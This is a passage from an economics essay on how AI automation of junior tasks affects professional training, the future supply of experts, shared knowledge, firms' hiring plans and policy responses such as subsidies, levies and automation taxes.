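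The ratio also assumes that AI takes over the easiest work first and moves up. Garicano admits in the Epoch AI interview that real AI is more uneven, often doing difficult things well and failing at simple ones. He responds that AI makes mistakes and that people have to know more than it does to catch them. He calls the knowledge they need the supervision threshold. This defence is reasonable for contract drafting, where a small error can be expensive and hard to see, but weaker where anybody can spot the error. In that case AI has taken the hard part of the job and, as in Autor and Thompson's model, the job no longer needs much training, so there is little for anyone to pay for.

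The 2017 model also assumes that the expert can teach at any speed and that the novice's work teaches nothing by itself. If trainees learn to recognise a dangerous clause by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, AI that takes over the reading removes their practice as well as the work they do in return for training. The model then understates the damage, because even a firm willing to train them without that return would have to create practice material.

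### Could juniors pay some other way?

The simplest alternative is lower pay. If $200,000 of the law firm's $600,000 cost is salary, the firm would break even if the associate worked for $60,000. That is a 70% cut, but the pay is still well above zero, so the assumption that juniors have nothing left to offer is too strong for the best-paid professions. That assumption is more accurate for jobs where starting pay is already close to what a graduate could earn in a shop.

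If juniors were paying in this way, starting salaries would have fallen sharply in exposed jobs. The payroll records show little sign of this. Azar and co-authors found a 6.3% fall in junior starting pay, which is much smaller than the cut in the example. Firms may be reluctant to offer humiliatingly low salaries, or graduates may be unwilling to accept them. Or firms may not want to hire juniors at any plausible wage.

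Lower pay may also fail to bring back automated work. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, point out that one worker's wage cut is too small to change a firm's decision to automate. If a law firm buys document-review software for the whole office, an associate who offers to work for less might get hired but still wouldn't review the documents.

Junior workers also pay for training with long hours. Ide reports that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week and under-report them to get around an 80-hour limit. Ide treats these hours as a hidden fee for working next to the best people, in jobs that would attract too many applicants even at a wage of zero. But this fee, like the others, is paid in routine work, and an extra 20 hours of filling in spreadsheets is worth very little to a bank whose software fills them in.

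Some of those bankers may accept the bargain to get a famous name on their CV rather than to learn a skill. Ide acknowledges this but thinks research on the lasting effects of first jobs shows that skill is an important part of what they gain. If only the name mattered, firms could keep offering it, and AI would threaten the bargain less.

Trainees could also borrow, but lenders are wary because they cannot repossess a skill as they could a car, or check how much tacit knowledge a trainee has gained. Garicano told Epoch AI that loans exist for some expensive courses, such as business degrees, often with a government guarantee. Selling a share of one's future earnings is harder still, because it leaves the trainee with less reason to work. He gives football as an exception, since a club that trained a player can collect a transfer fee when the player moves.

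The remaining option is for trainees to promise to stay on at reduced pay after training, which Rayo mentions in Kellogg Insight as possible but costly for the trainee. This would solve the problem if firms could enforce the promise, but the problem arises in the model because they can't. A contract strong enough to keep people would also stop them from moving to jobs where they would be more useful.

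Each of these alternatives has some chance of working, and I suspect some mixture of them will keep training going at prestigious firms, which have plenty of applicants who can give something up in return for it. A small accounting practice is in a weaker position because its trainees have less to look forward to and it would struggle if one left.

### Evidence on training since 2023

There is very little direct evidence on how AI affects juniors' training. Yu and Moon's interviews suggest that some employers now give AI the simple work juniors used to do, but they interviewed only six senior engineers, and juniors can lose some tasks without learning less.

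Garicano's newsletter repeats a New York Times columnist's account of a technology executive whose company had stopped hiring engineers below a grade that usually takes three to seven years to reach. Becker would expect this, since the company gets engineers whose training other employers paid for. A single anecdote doesn't show how common the practice is, or whether the company ever trained many people.

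The hiring data are consistent with the theory but don't test it. Junior hiring has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, as it would if the payment for training had lost its value. But it would also fall if firms gave no thought to training and just had less work for juniors, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model.

Their finding that adopting firms have kept adding senior staff is harder for an optimist to explain, because it suggests that AI has raised the value of experts, which ought to make training more attractive. Either the floor has risen faster than the ceiling, or these firms expect to hire their senior staff from other firms. Garicano and Rayo's model leaves out the second possibility because it contains only one expert and one novice.

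A better test would use the model's most distinctive prediction, that training gets shorter where the floor has risen a lot and stays the same length where the ratio is still above e. Firms have records of how long their associates take to reach each grade, how many hours clients pay for and what each cohort costs to supervise. Comparing those records from before and after 2023 would reveal much more about the bargain than another count of job advertisements.

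## What fewer entry-level jobs would do to the future supply of experts

A firm that stops training juniors can usually replace its retiring seniors by recruiting from competitors. If most firms in a field stop training juniors at once, the whole field runs short of seniors, but only after several years, because juniors hired today would become seniors in the 2030s. The fall in junior hiring is too recent for such a shortage to show up in employment records. Economists have therefore used models to study the question, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions about how fast beginners learn and how much work AI will leave for experts.

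### Replacing the seniors who leave

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that have a fixed amount of work to divide between juniors and seniors. Seniors get through more of it. In each period some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave. The number of seniors stays constant only if newly qualified ones replace those who go:

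juniors × q × (1 − d_J) = seniors × d_S

Here q is the learning rate, the chance that a junior acquires a senior's skill in a given period, and d_J and d_S are the shares of juniors and seniors who leave. Rearranging,

juniors per senior = d_S / [q × (1 − d_J)]

Suppose both exit rates are 0.2 a year and the learning rate is 0.2. The ratio of juniors to seniors is then 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.8), or 1.25, so a firm with 100 seniors needs 125 juniors. Each year 20 of them qualify and stay, replacing the 20 seniors who leave. Management consultants call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid, and one with fewer a diamond. If AI doubled the learning rate to 0.4, the ratio would fall to 0.63 and the firm would permanently change from a pyramid to a diamond.

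A diamond of this kind isn't heading for a shortage of seniors, since it needs fewer juniors only because each one qualifies sooner. But Friebel and colleagues consider only the case in which AI speeds up learning. Several of the experiments on learning suggest that AI can slow it down by doing the work that would have taught the skill. If the learning rate fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the ratio would rise to 1.67, and the firm would need a third more juniors to maintain the same number of seniors. An employer who cuts junior hiring while AI is slowing the remaining juniors down therefore compounds the future shortage of seniors, because fewer people are training and each takes longer to qualify.

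### A freeze, a shortage and a lost cohort

The ratio of juniors to seniors that a firm needs does not depend on productivity. If the amount of work is fixed, a tool that lets everybody do more work shrinks the whole firm, but the same share of seniors still leaves each year, so the firm still needs the same number of juniors per senior.

The firm may not shrink smoothly, however. When the tool arrives, the firm's existing seniors can suddenly do much more of the work, so it cuts the juniors. The table follows a simulation by Friebel and colleagues in which the firm has 100 tasks to do in each period. AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 tasks to 2.42 and a junior's only from 1 to 1.02. The learning rate is 79%, and the exit rates are 41% for seniors and 50% for juniors, which would be reasonable if a period lasted about five years.

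| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

In period 1 the firm hires almost no juniors. By period 2 it has fewer seniors than it will want in the long run, because the usual number left and almost no juniors qualified to replace them. It then hires a large group of juniors to do the missing work. Friebel and colleagues call the people who reached working age in period 1 a "lost cohort". Almost none of them could get a job in which to learn, while people who reached working age one period later had 40 jobs to compete for.

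Firms in the model don't hire ahead to prevent this, because each expects to find seniors on the open market when it needs them. Even when seniors trained in-house are more productive than outsiders, an extra junior's wages exceed what the firm expects to gain later. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because nobody would have learned anything ten years later. In the model, however, replacing them could still be a sound financial decision for each of his competitors.

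How bad the shortage gets depends on the numbers. Seniors dip below their long-run level only if a senior's output, measured in juniors, is greater than

(1 − d_S) / [q × (1 − d_J)]

In the simulation, the threshold is about 1.5, and a senior with AI does the work of 2.4 juniors. With the earlier rates of 0.2, the threshold is 5. Suppose that in this second case seniors do twice as much as juniors, and AI makes everyone 20% more productive. The firm cuts its juniors from 125 to 71 and later rebuilds to 104, while its seniors decline gradually from 100 to 83 and go no lower. There is still a lost cohort, but it doesn't lead to a shortage of experts.

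Friebel and colleagues don't estimate these rates for any real profession. The model probably makes recovery look too easy in one respect, because some juniors qualify in their first period, however short, which no first-year surgeon or auditor could do. But it also leaves out some remedies. Exit rates are fixed, whereas a shortage would presumably raise seniors' pay and persuade some to retire later or come back.

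The assumption that the amount of work is fixed matters just as much. If the model lets new firms enter and customers buy much more when prices fall, junior hiring rises at first, because the new firms need staff and experienced workers take time to train. When this large cohort qualifies, it crowds out the next one.

Friebel and colleagues looked for signs of these patterns in job advertisements on American company websites, counting jobs that required up to two years' experience as junior and those that required six or more as senior. After late 2022, more technology and finance firms advertised no junior jobs at all, and the ratio of junior to senior advertisements fell. They think the fall in the ratio suggests faster learning, because that is the only AI effect they consider that would lower it permanently. But a long hiring freeze, high interest rates or anything else that made firms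 cautious about hiring beginners could also lower it. Three years of advertisements are too few to distinguish a permanent change from a slow recovery.

### Learning from weaker experts

A profession could also lose expertise without losing any entry-level jobs. In Ide's growth model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts hire novices for routine tasks, and a novice who works beside an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and ends up exactly as skilled.

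Each expert who takes novices takes n of them, and n is greater than 1. Since each generation is the same size, only the best 1/n of experts have any novices. If n is 4, the top quarter of experts teach everybody, and the weakest member of the next generation is as good as the expert who stood at the top-quarter mark in this one. Output therefore grows in each generation by the factor

1 + g = n^θ

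where θ describes how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. At θ = 0.5, the expert at the top-quarter mark is twice as skilled as the weakest, so output doubles (4^0.5 = 2). For an economy that grows by 2% a year with generations 20 years apart, the factor is 1.49 and n has to be about 2.2.

If software takes over some of the novices' tasks, each of the best experts needs fewer novices, and those they turn away go to weaker experts who previously had none. Output jumps because the software does the tasks better and more experts are now working. But more people learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors. In the example Ide plots, software replaces 0.5 of every 1.7 novices and does their tasks twice as well. By the formula, output is at first 68% higher than it would be without automation. The ratio between the two falls by 16% with each generation, and after three generations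 output is slightly lower than it would be without automation.

If s is the share of novice places that each expert gives up, annual growth falls from 2% to

1.02 × (1 − s)^(θ/20) − 1

| Novice places lost per expert | Annual growth | Loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 0 |
| 2% | 1.95% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.87% | 0.13 |
| 13% | 1.65% | 0.35 |
| 30% | 1.09% | 0.91 |

In the September 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual US growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and that automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. Those losses correspond to experts taking on 2% and 13% fewer novices. If the number of novices fell by the same percentage as the number of tasks, the losses would be 0.13 and 0.91 points. Even a loss of 0.35 points a year would leave the economy about 16% smaller after 50 years than it would otherwise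 be, before counting the gains from adopting the software. The main text of the June 2026 version omits these estimates, which are best treated as a rough guide to scale.

Experts in the model automate too much because of the training bargain described in the previous section. Working beside a leading expert is worth a great deal to a novice and to everyone that novice will later teach. Demand for such places far exceeds supply. McKinsey, the consulting firm, accepts about 0.6% of applicants. Novices would pay for a place if they could, but they have only their work to offer. So when the expert decides whether to buy the software, they compare it only with the novice's routine work, which the software does better. Ide proves that this automation lowers total welfare if society gives enough weight to the future, and raises it otherwise.

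Several things could weaken or reverse this result. If the automated tasks taught novices nothing, removing them does not harm learning. New technology may also create work for novices. And if software frees enough of an expert's time, the expert can run more projects and take on more novices. Ide thinks displacement has been the stronger effect so far, because junior employment has fallen in exposed jobs. But the model is about whom the remaining juniors work for, which that evidence does not show, and the only signs of graduates moving to weaker firms are press reports.

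There is better evidence that first jobs affect later careers. Ide cites a study by Paul Oyer, which found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that young Spaniards whose first employer was large went on to earn more, though neither his study nor Oyer's involves automation.

AI might also do some of the mentors' teaching. In the 2025 version, Ide found that AI advisers, which give novices some of an expert's insight, make up for part of the loss. But they also give people less reason to learn. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $100,000 of work a year and an untrained one $40,000, so training is worth $60,000 a year. If an adviser lifts the untrained lawyer to $70,000 and does nothing for the trained one, training is worth only $30,000, and fewer people will put up with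 years of drudgery to get it. The customer support assistant narrowed the gap in a similar way, bringing new agents close to experienced ones and doing little for the best agents.

### The stock of shared knowledge

Professionals learn much of what they know from shared sources such as textbooks, forums and published cases. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine what happens to this shared knowledge when AI answers people's questions about their own situations. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk they can personally bear (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). People usually learn both at once, and their effort adds a little to what everyone knows.

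AI agents give advice tailored to the user, so the user makes less effort and adds less to the shared stock of knowledge. Shared knowledge also makes individual effort more rewarding, so as the stock shrinks, people make even less effort. Simple arithmetic, much cruder than the model, shows how these losses can compound. Suppose a profession adds 1,000 useful answers a year to its forums and 10% of the existing ones go out of date each year, so the stock settles at 10,000. AI then cuts contributions by 30%.

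- If contributions don't depend on the stock, it settles at 7,000.
- If a 10% smaller stock lowers contributions by a further 5% or so, it settles at 4,900.
- If a 10% smaller stock lowers contributions by 10%, the stock shrinks by 3% a year and never settles.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the last kind of outcome knowledge collapse. It happens if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, even though the personal advice they get is excellent. More accurate AI therefore makes people better off only up to a point. The Stone Center's summary concludes that governments should pause AI agents until the stock of knowledge recovers and then cap their accuracy permanently. That is a drastic remedy to base on an untested model, since a cap would immediately harm every patient or client who gets worse advice. The model also supports a much less harmful remedy, because better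 ways of pooling what people know always help in the model.

Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accepts the mechanism but argues that collapse is far from certain. Kallel's evidence includes a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall fits the model, because a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question. But the figure measures contributions to one site, and programmers' shared knowledge could still be growing elsewhere.

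In the model, each generation also makes the same choices, and older people don't teach younger ones. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including this teaching would change the results about when the stock of knowledge is stable. Teaching would probably slow any decline, but a field that stops taking juniors eventually runs out of older experts too. A bigger omission is AI's own contribution to shared knowledge, which in the model comes only from people. An AI system that worked out general principles and published them would refill the stock, and this is no longer far-fetched.

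Feeding AI answers back into shared knowledge creates its own problems. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of training data reliably improves learning. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

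### Whether the missing experts will be needed

The strongest objection to this argument is that AI may be doing the experts' work by the time the shortage arrives. Someone who starts as a junior in 2026 might become a senior in 2036, and AI is improving on a much shorter timescale.

METR tracks this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put the figure at about an hour in March 2025, and it has risen quickly since. If it doubled every four months from that starting point, models would reach tasks that take a person one working year (2,000 hours) in late 2028 and ten working years in late 2029, when someone who started a junior job in 2026 would be three years into it.

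Such an extrapolation goes far beyond the data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. *Against the METR graph*, from the AI news site Transformer, objects to treating a measure of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general. A time horizon also measures how long a task takes to do, not how long it takes to learn. An experienced lawyer may need only a minute to notice a dangerous clause, but ten years of practice to develop that ability. The time horizon does not show whether models are already good at many such one-minute judgements.

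Ide replies that even if AI makes some existing expertise obsolete, people will still need judgement to know when its output is reliable. This is convincing while AI makes mistakes that only experts catch, but less so as AI gets better at checking its own work. The judgement required may also differ from what today's seniors would teach. In the patent data, workers whose skills belonged to an older generation of technology lost ground even when demand for their occupation grew.

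Training experts can be worthwhile even if nobody is sure they will be needed. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train an expert now, and lacking that expert in ten years would cost society $1 million, which is worth about $610,000 today at 5% interest. Training is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the expert is above about one in three, so it would still be worthwhile if there were a 60% chance that AI would replace the profession. The numbers are invented, but the case for training is fairly robust because a shortage of experts who take ten years to train can't be fixed quickly. A firm would reach a different answer because it pays the $200,000 but bears only part of the $1 million loss, and a trainee might too because they risk wasting a decade.

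Friebel and colleagues and Ide both treat AI as a single improvement, after which the economy adjusts. Continuous improvement could prolong the hiring freeze indefinitely. Suppose AI raises what each senior can do by 25% a year at the firm that loses 20% of its seniors a year and has a fixed amount of work. Once the seniors can do all the work, those who remain each year can still do it, so the firm never needs another junior and notices no shortage. But if the improvement stalled after ten years, the firm would have 11 of its original 100 seniors left and nobody in training to replace them.

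## What is being done to keep routes into skilled work open

IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, partly to avoid the kind of shortage the models predict. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, says in the company's own account of the plan that without new recruits IBM would have no pipeline of staff in three to five years.

IBM's new entry-level jobs differ from the old ones. LaMoreaux told a conference that AI could now do most of what IBM's beginners did two or three years earlier, according to Axios (*IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). A junior developer who used to write code for 34 hours a week now spends time with clients, works on marketing or builds new products. Nobody yet knows whether a developer trained this way will be able to judge a large piece of code ten years later.

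LaMoreaux also argued that a firm that hires no juniors has to poach mid-level staff at a premium of about 30%. Becker would reply that rivals can offer the same premium to the people IBM trains, so IBM saves money only if its recruits stay for less than they could earn elsewhere. Many probably will, given the frictions Acemoglu and Pischke describe.

IBM has not given a starting number, so the tripling is also hard to interpret. Its definition of entry-level includes people changing careers or returning to work, and it cut about 1% of its 270,000 staff in 2025.

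### Accounting and consulting firms

Before 2025, the four largest accounting firms cut their combined British intake from about 6,500 recruits to 5,400 in a year, based on figures in HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring*. KPMG made the steepest cut, from 1,399 to 942. In the US, PwC planned to cut its yearly hiring of junior associates from 3,242 to 2,197 by its 2028 financial year, according to a leaked slideshow described in Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring*.

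PwC blamed both technology and fewer staff leaving. The drop in departures alone could have a large effect. In the earlier example, a firm with 100 seniors, a learning rate of 0.2 and exit rates of 0.2 has to hire 45 juniors a year. If both exit rates fall to 0.15, it needs to hire only 28, more than a third fewer, without any AI.

By 2026 the cuts in Britain seemed to have slowed. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that PwC UK took on about 1,300 beginners, much the same as the year before. Its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blamed weak recruitment on the economy, not AI, and expected hiring to recover. In the US, PwC's chief executive told Business Insider that the firm had hired fewer consultants and accountants than two years earlier but would keep adding data scientists and engineers, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*.

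Several management consultancies planned to raise their junior hiring. City AM's *BCG, Bain and Alvarez to ramp up entry level hiring* reports that Bain's British office planned to hire 25% more graduates than the year before, and that BCG expected to hire the same number or slightly more. McKinsey planned to increase hiring in North America by 12% in 2026, according to People Matters' *McKinsey rejects AI job fears, to boost hiring by 12% in 2026*. A McKinsey partner told Poets&Quants (2026) that the firm had raised its targets for both interns and full-time recruits, though it doesn't publish the numbers.

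Job advertisements show a less encouraging trend. Learning News' *Consulting firms cut junior hiring as AI reshapes workforce* cites Revelio Labs figures showing that leading firms' hiring of consultants is about 40% below its 2023 peak, while hiring of senior consultants has risen 55% since 2020. A recent increase in hiring is compatible with this decline, because a firm that cut its intake by 40% and then raised it by 25% would still hire a quarter fewer people than at the peak. Bain says its graduate hiring will be well above pre-pandemic levels, so it may be doing better than the rest of the industry.

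These firms sell advice on AI, so they benefit from saying that it creates jobs for young people. Their hiring plans are useful evidence that employers disagree about how many beginners they need, but much weaker evidence of what AI is doing to junior work.

### Replacing lost practice

PwC UK has decided not to automate or offshore some routine tasks so that juniors can learn from them. Its chief people officer, Phillippa O'Connor, said juniors need to learn where judgement enters an audit that might look "black and white" to a machine, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). She said PwC had considered cutting more junior roles, then asked how it would have trained its managers three to five years later. The firm was also removing what it called lower-value activities, and it did not say how much work it had protected.

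Other firms are trying to teach faster. Deloitte changed its three-year graduate audit training in England and Wales from September 2026 to move graduates up the learning curve more quickly, according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). Ward-Brennan's *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (2026) reports that all four firms had overhauled their programmes or were doing so. O'Connor said a trainee at PwC now does what a senior associate did three to five years ago. That shows that trainees produce more with AI, but the learning experiments found that this does not necessarily mean they can do more without it.

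The law firm Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates spend about 400 billable hours learning to use AI tools (Ropes & Gray, 2025). That is about a fifth of the 1,900 hours required each year (Karabin, 2025). At the $500 an hour used in the earlier law firm example, the firm gives up as much as $200,000 per associate. The cost is lower if software already does some of the work that would have filled those hours. The programme may make associates better at checking AI's work, but it doesn't replace the experience of drafting or reviewing contracts by hand.

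A more direct remedy is to have beginners attempt tasks themselves before using AI. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026), written with PwC, treats the design of junior jobs as one of four areas for action. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of that report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work*, describes a "human first" rule at some companies, under which juniors research a question by hand and use AI only to refine the result. The rule fits the finding that people learn more when they attempt a task themselves, but it is hard to enforce when trainees have deadlines and access to a chatbot.

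Simulation avoids this conflict because no client is waiting. *Move over, "Death of the billable hour"* (Engelland, 2026) presents AI-powered simulations as an answer to the training problem in law firms. The article comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software. The best evidence for simulation comes from surgery. In 2002, Neal Seymour and co-authors randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to train either in the usual way or with extra practice on a virtual reality simulator. When the residents later removed gallbladders from real patients, the simulator group made about 1.2 errors per operation, compared with 7.4 in the other group.

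The surgical simulator trial had only sixteen participants. Simulation is also harder to use for teaching negotiation than surgery, because a simulator can show at once that an instrument has touched the wrong tissue, while a badly drafted clause may not cause trouble for years. Tools built to teach have had mixed results. The Turkish tutor prevented harm but didn't improve exam scores, while AI coaching in empathy worked well. Simulation also doesn't help firms cover the cost of training, because clients don't pay for practice contracts.

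### Paying for training

Some firms pay for general training even though many trainees will leave. Ward-Brennan reports that the big accounting firms see departing trainees as future clients, because many rise to senior jobs at companies that buy audits and advice. This gives the firms a return that Becker's model leaves out, but a small practice can't rely on it.

Trainees are already paying a little more for their training through lower real wages. Starting pay for consultants at the big accounting firms had not risen since 2022, according to The Irish Times (2025). At 3% inflation, three years of frozen pay is a real cut of about 8%, far less than the 70% cut the law firm in the earlier example would need.

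Governments can subsidize firms that hire trainees. The usual objection is that employers collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. If firms would hire 100 trainees without help, and a subsidy of $10,000 per trainee raises that to 110, the government spends $1.1 million to get ten more trainees, or $110,000 for each. In 2007, Samuel Muehlemann and co-authors found that the net cost of an apprentice affected whether a Swiss firm trained at all, but had no significant effect on how many apprentices it took once it had decided to train. Subsidies to firms that already train would therefore mostly be wasted.

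A subsidy works best for firms that lose only a little on each trainee. One firm in the earlier examples lost $21,000 on a trainee over the whole training period, so a payment slightly above that would change its decision. The same payment would have little effect on the law firm that lost $140,000 a year on an associate. Paying only for hires above last year's number would cut the waste, but a struggling firm that worked to keep its intake steady would get nothing.

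France has run the largest recent experiment with apprenticeships in white-collar work. From 2020 it paid employers several thousand euros for each new apprentice, and yearly starts rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to about 850,000 in 2023. More than half of the new apprentices were in higher education, so the scheme reached well beyond the manual trades. The French national audit office, the Cour des comptes, concluded in 2022 that apprenticeship improves job prospects most for people with less schooling and much less for those on advanced courses. The government has since reduced the bonus.

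A levy deals with poaching by charging firms whether or not they train. Since 2017, British employers have paid 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million, and in England they can spend the money on apprenticeship training. A consultancy with a pay bill of £103 million owes £500,000 even if it trains no one, which gives it a reason to train. But apprenticeship starts in England fell by 24%, from 494,900 to 375,800, in the levy's first full year. The government had introduced stricter rules on training time, which probably explains part of the fall. Many employers spent levy money on existing staff. The money covers course fees but not wages or senior colleagues' time, which are the main costs of teaching a beginner in an office.

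The other approach is to require trainees to repay the firm if they leave, which is a workable version of the promise that trainees in Garicano and Rayo's model can't make. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied a large American trucking company that charged new drivers for their training if they quit too soon. This reduced quitting and raised the company's profits from training, but Hoffman and Burks estimate that the contracts also made the drivers worse off. Firms can use such contracts to recover the cost of good training or to trap people in bad jobs, and outsiders may struggle to tell which a firm is doing.

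### Taxing the automation of beginners' work

Ide suggests several possible policies, including subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, public support for apprenticeships, and a tax or limit on tools that automate entry-level tasks. Leading experts in Ide's model tend to automate too much, and such a tax could offset this. Ide proposes it only where evidence shows that a particular tool's harm to the transfer of knowledge outweighs its benefits, and nobody has yet shown this for any tool.

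Ide's spreadsheet example shows how hard it would be to identify such a tool. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but also created work for junior analysts, such as standardising data and checking complicated formulas. A tax in the 1980s would have fallen on a technology that gave many beginners their first job. A headcount test would not solve this problem either. Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank, warned that robot taxes are especially hard to apply to a firm whose total staff grows while some groups lose their jobs. The AI adopters that have added senior staff while hiring fewer juniors fit this description.

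*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses a tax on each automated task in a market where competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group. The government could set the rate from sector-wide figures, but to collect the tax it would need to know how much each firm had automated. Records of firms' AI purchases might help. Even an imprecise tax could help, because the harm grows with the square of the gap between actual and ideal automation, so closing half the gap removes three quarters of the harm. This assumes that the tax falls on the right activity, which is hard to ensure for entry-level work.

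Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found that taxing robots can reduce inequality only by making the economy substantially less efficient. In the 2022 version, the best tax falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing about robots. That argument doesn't apply to Ide's tax, because a young accountant who knows exactly what AI will do still can't pay to work beside a better mentor.

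Subsidising good junior posts avoids having to define automation, but the quality of those posts is hard to measure. The important factor in Ide's model is which expert a novice works with, and a subsidy per head pays the same whether the mentor is excellent or poor.

### Who gets the jobs that remain

PwC UK received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places in its 2026 intake, 35% more than the year before. (The 1,300 recruits reported later may exclude some programmes.) AI has made applications quicker to write, which may explain part of the increase. O'Connor said the increase had let the firm "raise the bar", and that the firm was giving more weight to qualities such as communication and empathy.

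Those qualities matter in client work, but interviewers tend to see them in people like themselves. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, banks and consultancies, and reported in 2012 that they often favoured candidates who shared their hobbies and background. PwC's American chief executive says the firm is recruiting more people from nontraditional backgrounds, though he gave no numbers.

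The evidence on education is mixed. In the 2025 version of their study, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at AI adopters fell most among graduates of middle-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. One explanation is that firms still want graduates of the most prestigious universities for their ability and those of the least prestigious for their lower pay. Azar and co-authors found that exposed firms' new juniors had less education than before, so employers are not simply reserving the remaining jobs for people with the best degrees. In the payroll data, young women in exposed occupations have fared worse than young men.

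Employers are also asking more of beginners. According to a PwC analysis of job advertisements reported by Fortune (2026), entry-level openings that ask for skills normally expected of senior staff have grown 35% since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk 10%. Applicants who have had a good internship can meet these requirements more easily, but getting one often depends on contacts or on parents who can help with rent.

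Sector-specific training has the strongest record of helping people without degrees or contacts. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers in one industry want, and help participants with problems such as transport. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of American programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12 to 34%, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. The trials included only applicants who passed the screening, so the results may not apply to others.

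Year Up is the programme closest to knowledge work. It gave low-income people aged 18 to 24 six months of training in fields such as computer support and financial operations, followed by a six-month internship at a large company. Employers paid more than half the cost. In a trial of about 2,500 applicants, those offered a place were still earning several thousand dollars a year more than the control group up to seven years later.

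The trial began in 2013, and computer support and back-office finance are now among the jobs most exposed to AI. A similar programme today might train people for work that disappears soon after they finish. The internship would probably keep its value better than the lessons, because it gives people without contacts a record of work that employers can check. Employers who pay for interns also have a reason to tell the programme when they no longer need a skill, whereas a college may find out only when its graduates can't find jobs.

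### Public measures in force by late 2026

Most current measures were designed for other problems. Since July 2026, American students have been able to use Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, for job training courses as short as eight weeks. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of students complete it and at least 70% find work. This protects students from useless courses, but placement rates reflect last year's job market, so a course could keep its funding for a while after demand for its skills falls.

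In January 2026, the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships in England for people aged 22 or over, to leave more money for younger beginners. Accounting firms had used these apprenticeships to train graduates as chartered accountants, so the cut made this route into the profession more expensive after intakes had already shrunk. The change may help school leavers if firms respond by recruiting more of them.

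Since January 2026, California has barred most new contracts that make workers repay their employer for training when they leave, with an exception for approved apprenticeships. The law protects workers such as truck drivers, but it also removes one way of financing general training outside those apprenticeships.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to say on mass layoff notices whether automation was a cause. These notices would miss most of the change in junior work, because firms have reduced hiring much more than they have laid people off, and an employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't have to file a notice.
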